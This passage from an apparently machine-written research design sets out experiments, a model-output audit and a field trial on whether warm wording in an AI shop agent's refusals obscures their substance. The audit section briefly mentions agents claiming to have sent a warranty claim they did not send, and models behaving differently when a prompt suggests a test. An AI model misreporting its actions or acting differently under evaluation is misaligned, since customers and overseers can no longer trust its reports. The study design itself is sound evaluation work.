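| Decision | Stated: "We will not refund them, and this decision is final. Our limit is 30 days, and you asked after 47." | Implied: "Our limit for refunds is 30 days, and we make no exceptions. You asked after 47." |
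| Next step | "The maker's warranty covers a free repair, which you can claim with this form." | The same |

Either opening can go with either decision, which gives four messages. The warm opening expresses regret about the headphones, not about the decision, because a line like "I know you hoped for your money back" would reveal the decision. Readers of the warm implied message would then have a clue that readers of the plain implied one lacked.

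A result based on one message could depend on a single odd sentence. Labrie and colleagues planned their trial around one scripted consultation, which is reasonable when each version needs actors and a film crew. Written messages need neither, so a test of AI agents could use about 20 scenarios. Some should be safety refusals, such as an agent declining to say how to combine two cleaning products, because people may react differently when a refusal protects them.

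### Do the messages contain the same facts?

Before the experiment, several careful readers who don't know its purpose each read one version of a scenario. They write down what the agent refused, why, whether the refusal is final, what the customer can do next, and anything the agent seems to promise. If the readers' answers differ between the warm and plain versions, the researchers rewrite the messages.

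The readers and participants answer much the same questions, but the check is not circular because their answers measure different things. The readers have the text in front of them and nothing at stake, so their answers show what information the message contains. Participants answer later from memory, after losing money, so their answers show what people take away from it. If the readers find the same facts in both versions but participants miss more of them in the warm one, the warmth has obscured those facts.

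Both openings are 23 words long, so length can't explain a difference in their effects, as it might have in Su's experiment on safety advice. But padding the plain opening can cause problems, because it delays the decision as a buffer does in a letter. Labrie and colleagues let the length of their videos vary because filler can have unwanted effects. To test whether the padding matters, an extra group could read the plain message without its opening.

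The researchers also need to know that people notice the warmth. A separate group rates how much the agent seems to care, because asking the participants themselves would draw their attention to it. When Labrie and colleagues tested extracts from their script on 63 people, some could not tell well-organised information from the standard version, so the researchers made the differences more obvious. In a later pilot, viewers gave the doctor an average of 7.57 out of 10 for empathy across all versions, which left little room for the caring versions to score higher. For the refund messages, it would be sensible to require that the warm versions score at least one point higher than the plain ones on a seven-point scale. If the gap is smaller, the warm messages need rewriting before a large experiment.

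### Refusals that can be wrong

Participants act as customers of a simulated shop, with real money at stake. Each makes 18 short requests, such as for a refund or a change of delivery address, and the agent turns down two. One refusal is justified and the other is mistaken, and their order is random.

The wording is the same whether a refusal is right or wrong. In the headphones scenario, only the date on the participant's receipt changes. The shop's returns page allows returns within 30 days for most of the year and within 90 days for purchases made in December, but the agent overlooks the December rule. A participant can find the mistake by opening the page, but not from the agent's tone.

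A refund is worth $1 to the participant. Disputing a refusal costs 50 cents and recovers the dollar only if the refusal was mistaken. Someone who disputes both the correct refusal and the mistaken one pays $1 and gets $1 back, which leaves them no better off than someone who accepts both. Someone who disputes only the mistaken one gains 50 cents. Participants therefore earn more by telling the two apart than by disputing or accepting every refusal.

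If a participant did nothing, it would be hard to interpret, especially after an implied refusal, because they might think the refund is on its way. Every participant therefore has to choose between dropping the request, disputing the answer and waiting for the money, and those who choose to wait have misunderstood the answer.

Half of the refusals are wrong, which is far more than a real shop would tolerate and may make participants suspicious. If the researchers report acceptance rates separately for justified and mistaken refusals, a shop can weight them by its own agent's error rate.

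### What to measure

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Comprehension | The participant says from memory what the agent refused, why, whether the answer is final and what to do next |
| Calibrated acceptance | The share who drop the request after a justified refusal, minus the share who drop it after a mistaken one |
| Uptake | The participant completes the repair form, which takes two minutes and earns a small bonus |
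| Distress | Short questionnaires on anxiety and anger, just after the refusals and the next day |
| Later reliance | The participant accepts or checks a further answer from the same agent, which is wrong for half of them |
| Satisfaction (secondary) | A rating of each message and of the agent |

Participants should answer comprehension questions in their own words before they see multiple-choice options, because the options give hints. Labrie and colleagues paired the two kinds of question this way and had two people score the open answers. Participants pass only if they get all four facts right. They also estimate how likely the shop is to reverse its decision, since someone can remember the word "final" and still hope it will. These questions come after both decisions and concern only the second refusal, because a test after the first would make people read the second more carefully.

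Calibrated acceptance is the percentage of justified refusals that participants accept minus the percentage of mistaken ones they accept. Wadhwa and colleagues used the same measure for advice. Suppose participants accept 80% of justified refusals and 50% of mistaken ones from the plain agent, and 86% and 56% from the warm agent. Calibrated acceptance is 30 percentage points for both agents. Only the separate rates would show that, for every hundred mistaken refusals, six more people give up money the shop owes them when the agent is warm.

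Acceptance can also be partial. Qin and colleagues treated it as a range, from willingness to think again to wanting to get around the refusal, for example by using another AI system. The main analysis needs a yes-or-no measure, but the researchers should also record who rephrases the request, asks for a human or complains.

Some people will accept a refusal because they never expected a refund. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI advice appropriately. In 20 of them, researchers recorded each person's own decision before showing the advice, which lets them separate people who changed their decision because of the advice from those who already agreed with it. For refusals, researchers could ask participants beforehand whether they think the shop owes them the money. But that question might prompt participants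 to check the returns page, so researchers should ask only a random half of them.

After both refusals, the agent tells participants how long the maker's warranty lasts, so that the experiment can measure later reliance. If a kind refusal makes an agent seem careful and honest, participants who saw the warm messages should check this answer less often and accept it more often when it is wrong. The simulated shop can record which of its pages participants open. Recording outside searches would require a tool like the browser extension that Yazan and colleagues used. A second session a week later would show whether any effect lasts.

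The average distress score could hide a few severe reactions, so the researchers should also count participants who score above a preset threshold.

Satisfaction comes last because it can reward the wrong behaviour. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, participants rated false answers above refusals. Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings also don't show whether people rely on an AI appropriately, since someone may highly trust a system that just agrees with them. If two messages do equally well on the other outcomes, satisfaction is a good way to choose between them.

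### What would count for and against warmth

The researchers should publish their predictions and analysis plan before they recruit anyone. Otherwise, with six outcomes and four messages, both supporters and critics of warmth could probably find a result that supports their view. The main comparison is between the warm and plain versions of the stated refusal, since that is the choice a careful developer faces.

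To show that warmth doesn't harm comprehension, the researchers need a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the data rule out a drop larger than a chosen margin. Finding no significant drop isn't enough, because a small experiment can miss a large one. Suppose the margin is 5 percentage points, each group has 800 people, and 85% of those who read the plain message pass the comprehension test. If 84% of those who read the warm message pass, the 95% confidence interval rules out a drop of more than about 4.5 points, which is within the margin. If 83% pass, the result is inconclusive, because the drop could be as large as 5.6 points.

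| Result | What follows |
|---|---|
| Uptake rises by at least 5 points, and the data rule out a 5-point loss in comprehension or calibrated acceptance and a 5-point rise in acceptance of mistaken refusals | Warmth helps |
| People accept more justified and more mistaken refusals | Warmth makes people more compliant, which is useful only where mistakes are rare and cheap |
| Comprehension falls by more than 5 points even when the agent states the refusal | Warmth hides the substance |
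| Comprehension falls only when the refusal is implied | Warm agents have to state their refusals |
| Only satisfaction rises, and the data rule out the harms | Warmth is a harmless courtesy |
| The intervals are too wide to decide | The experiment was too small, and neither side can claim it |

Choosing the margin is a value judgement. A drop of 5 percentage points means 50 more people in every 1,000 misunderstand a refusal. A shop might accept that for refusals about headphones, but nobody should accept it for refusals about medicine doses. Large increases in distress would also count against warmth, whatever the other outcomes.

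### How many people would it take?

The number of people needed in each group for the comprehension test is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² ≈ 800

The 1.96 limits the chance of wrongly declaring warmth safe to 2.5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of declaring it safe if it has no effect. The variance of a pass-or-fail score when 85% pass is 0.85 × 0.15. The 2 accounts for random error in both groups, and 0.05 is the margin. Four groups of 800 total 3,200 people.

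The calculation assumes that warmth doesn't affect comprehension at all. If warmth lowers comprehension by 2 points, the chance of showing that the drop is less than 5 points falls to a little under 40%. Even if warmth has no effect, halving the 5-point margin would require four times as many people.

| Question | People per group |
|---|---|
| Does warmth lower comprehension by less than 5 points? | 800 |
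| Does it lower comprehension by less than 2 points? | 5,000 |
| Does its effect on comprehension differ by 5 points between stated and implied refusals? | 1,600 |
| Does it change calibrated acceptance by 5 points? | 2,600 |

The third question is whether the effect of warmth depends on whether the refusal is stated or implied, which is called an interaction. To answer it, the researchers subtract the effect of warmth in implied refusals from its effect in stated ones. The result includes random error from all four groups, so its variance is twice that of a comparison between two groups, and detecting an effect of the same size takes twice as many people per group. Interactions are also often smaller than the effects they modify. Detecting one of 2.5 points would take 6,400 people per group, or 25,600 in all.

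The effect of warmth on calibrated acceptance is an interaction too, because it depends on whether warmth changes acceptance of justified refusals more than acceptance of mistaken ones. If people accept 80% of justified refusals and 50% of mistaken ones, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.41 per person, more than three times the 0.1275 for comprehension. With 800 people per group, the experiment would reliably detect a change in the difference between the two acceptance rates only if it were at least about 9 points.

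A reasonable compromise is 2,600 people in each of the two stated groups and 800 in each of the two implied ones, or 6,800 altogether. That is enough for the main comparison and to detect an interaction of about 6 points in comprehension. It is 22 times the average of 309 participants in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Paying participants would cost about $20,000, plus bonuses and fees, at the $2.94 each that Nahar and colleagues paid for a session of about 17 minutes.

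These figures are rough because they were calculated as if a person's two decisions were unrelated and all scenarios were alike. Wadhwa and colleagues estimated that their 244 decisions from 61 health workers carried as much information as 140 to 190 independent ones. A pilot would show how much larger the experiment has to be.

Attention checks should come before the refusals. If researchers excluded people for misreading a refusal, and warmth had caused the misreading, they would be discarding evidence of the harm they were looking for. For the same reason, they should keep participants who didn't notice the warmth.

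### Auditing what a warm model writes

The online experiment can show that a carefully written warm message is safe, but a shop's agent writes its own messages. The second stage therefore tests whether making a model warmer changes the substance of its refusals.

The researchers write 500 customer requests, each with an answer key that gives the right decision, the reason, whether it is final and the next step. The agent should grant about half of them, so that the audit also catches a warm model that says yes too often. Each request goes five times to five versions of the same model, which produces 12,500 replies:

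- the model with its usual system prompt;
- the model with a warm system prompt;
- the model with the same warm prompt plus a rule to include all four facts;
- a copy fine-tuned on warm refusals;
- a copy fine-tuned on the same refusals with their tone unchanged.

The researchers could use the warm prompt from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's study, which *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* reproduces. The prompt instructs the model to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend" and to give reassurance, but to change only its style. The audit shows whether the model does both. If the rule about the four facts solves the problem, developers have an easy remedy. For an agent that can act, the researchers also have to compare each message with the system's logs, because an agent may say it has sent a warranty claim when it hasn't.

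Reading 12,500 replies would take people weeks, so another model does most of the judging. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) allows this mainly on the condition that evaluators check the model judge against human judgements on a representative sample. It also tells them to adjust their prompts on one set of items and report results on another, and to repeat each item, since a model's answers can vary even at its least random setting. This guidance comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has members from nine countries and the European Union. It builds on a US draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment until March 2026.

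The Network's advice is mainly for tests of what models can do, and it expressly excludes tests of refusals, of agents and of how models tend to behave. An audit of warm refusals is all three, so the advice is a minimum. Its warning that models may act differently when something in the prompt suggests a test seems especially relevant here. The requests should therefore look like real customers' messages, with spelling mistakes and irrelevant details.

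Model judges are better at some questions than others. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, the judge's agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) was 0.93 for apologies but only 0.61 for whether a reply supplied useful alternative help. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, had people rate 198 replies. The judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.56 for how technical a reply was and 0.42 for how helpful it was, though the people agreed with each other even less. The judge in the audit should therefore check whether a reply gives the deadline, not whether it is clear or helpful.

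It is less clear whether the judge should assess all four facts at once. In tests of automated grading by RAND, a research organisation, a single set of marking instructions worked better than more complicated methods, and splitting the criteria did consistently worse. The audit needs a separate answer for each fact, but the judge could give all four in one reply. The researchers can try both methods and keep the one whose answers agree better with people's.

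Even a fairly good judge distorts the results. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how to correct for this. Suppose the judge has to decide whether a refusal says that the decision is final. Its sensitivity is the share of refusals containing the statement in which it finds one. Its specificity is the share of refusals without the statement that it marks correctly. Then

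true share = (judged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and it finds the statement in 78% of plain refusals and 66% of warm ones. The corrected shares are 80% and 60%, so the judge's errors reduced a 20-point gap to 12 points.

The correction can fail if kind wording leads the judge to find the statement where it is missing. If the judge's specificity for warm refusals is only 0.5, it will find the statement in 74% of them when the true share is 60%, and the warm model will look almost as clear as the plain one. People therefore need to check separate samples of warm and plain refusals. In one example with the error rates above, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 human-checked replies to estimate a share to within about 5 points either way. With 200 for each tone, the difference between them would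 be uncertain by about 7 points either way, so detecting a smaller difference would require more human checks or a better judge.

For the analysis, NIST recommends generalised linear mixed models, a statistical method that can account for some requests being harder than others. Using data from 22 language models, NIST found that the method often measures uncertainty more precisely.

### Following customers for several weeks

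The field trial measures effects that a single session can't show. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance on AI develops over time. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recommend judging advice by its outcomes, which may take days or weeks to appear, and tracking whether people check what an AI tells them. For the refund agent, the main outcome is whether the maker receives a warranty claim within eight weeks.

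The shop randomly assigns each customer, not each message, to a warm or plain agent. If customers got both styles, they could compare them, and the researchers couldn't tell which style had influenced a later decision. Assigning by customer also shows how people react to repeated refusals. Sympathy may become less effective with repeated use, as explanations seemed to in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. A customer who reads "I'm sorry" for the third time may start to see it as a script. The researchers should compare the tones separately for first, second and later refusals. They should also have the agent vary its phrases for some customers, to learn whether people tire of warmth or only of repetition.

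The researchers plant mistakes in the online experiment, but doing that in the field would take money from real customers, so there they have to look for mistakes the agent makes on its own. Each week, staff who don't know which tone the customer received review a random sample of denials. If they find a mistake, they pay the refund that day. The researchers can then check the records to see whether the customer had already disputed the denial.

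This takes a lot of reviewing. If 5% of denials are wrong, reviewing 4,000 of them would turn up about 200 mistakes, or 100 for each tone. If half of the customers accept these mistaken denials, the trial could reliably detect only a difference in acceptance of about 20 percentage points between the tones. Detecting a 10-point difference would take nearly 16,000 reviews. The field trial is therefore better for measuring uptake and repeated refusals, and the online experiment is better for measuring calibrated acceptance.

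Records alone won't explain why customers behaved as they did. Someone who left without claiming the repair may have bought new headphones, missed the link or been too annoyed to continue. A refund trial could combine annotated conversations with questionnaires, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) did in a pilot programme for evaluating AI applications, described in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*.

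### Testing in other cultures

A sentence that sounds kind in one language may sound false or overfamiliar in another, so translating the messages is not enough. Wadhwa and colleagues had four local staff review their chatbots' wording. The staff changed "many" health workers to health workers "in your block", because workers are influenced more by what others in the same district do. The researchers then asked five workers who they thought was speaking in each version. A refund experiment needs the same kind of check in every country, and new ratings of warmth.

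Measuring behaviour helps when comparing cultures. Wadhwa and colleagues recorded decisions partly because people in some settings tend to agree with a researcher or give the answer that seems polite. A choice that costs 50 cents is less prone to this problem, provided the amount is worth about the same to people in each country.

Testing whether the effect of warmth differs between two countries means estimating another interaction, which requires many participants. Running the full experiment in two very different countries would be better than recruiting a few hundred people in each of ten.

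### Consent, vulnerable people and stopping

Participants in the online experiment can't know in advance that some refusals are deliberately wrong, or they would check everything. They can consent to a study of an AI shopping agent that may make mistakes. Afterwards, the researchers should explain which refusals were wrong and pay everyone the full bonus for them. Wadhwa et al. similarly told their participants at the end that some answers had been deliberately wrong and that the colleagues and official messages in the study were invented.

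Before a field trial, the shop should ask customers for permission. It can tell them that it is comparing different wordings, that the wording won't affect any decision, and that they can opt out and keep the same service. People who agree may be more patient than those who don't, which limits the conclusions. Hiding the trial in the terms of service would give a more typical sample, but it would test persuasion on people who had not knowingly agreed to it.

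The randomized trial should exclude people in crisis. If a customer mentions suicide, the agent should stop using the trial's wording and connect them to help. Clinicians could lead a separate study comparing two ways of explaining the agent's limits. Everyone in that study would get the same immediate connection to a counsellor.

However, the trial should not exclude everyone who might be vulnerable. Customers who read with difficulty, are short of money or feel anxious may be harmed most by a misleading refusal, and a trial without them would provide little evidence about whether warmth is safe for them. The researchers can include them with extra safeguards, such as an easy way to reach a person, and report their comprehension separately. Labrie and colleagues planned to measure health literacy and anxiety for a similar reason. They also arranged a thorough debriefing because their participants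 had personal experience of cancer and might find the video upsetting.

A group independent of the shop should watch the results and have the power to stop the trial. It needs stopping rules written in advance, because repeated checking produces false alarms. If warmth makes no difference and the group tests five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding a difference at least once. It should therefore require very strong evidence before ending the trial early because warmth seems to work. A lower standard is appropriate for stopping because of harm, since customers lose very little if the group stops a test of wording by mistake.

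The rules could require the shop to switch everyone to the plain agent if customers with the warm one are clearly more likely to accept mistaken denials, or if their comprehension falls below a set level. If either agent fails even once to connect someone in crisis to help, the trial should pause immediately until the group knows what went wrong.
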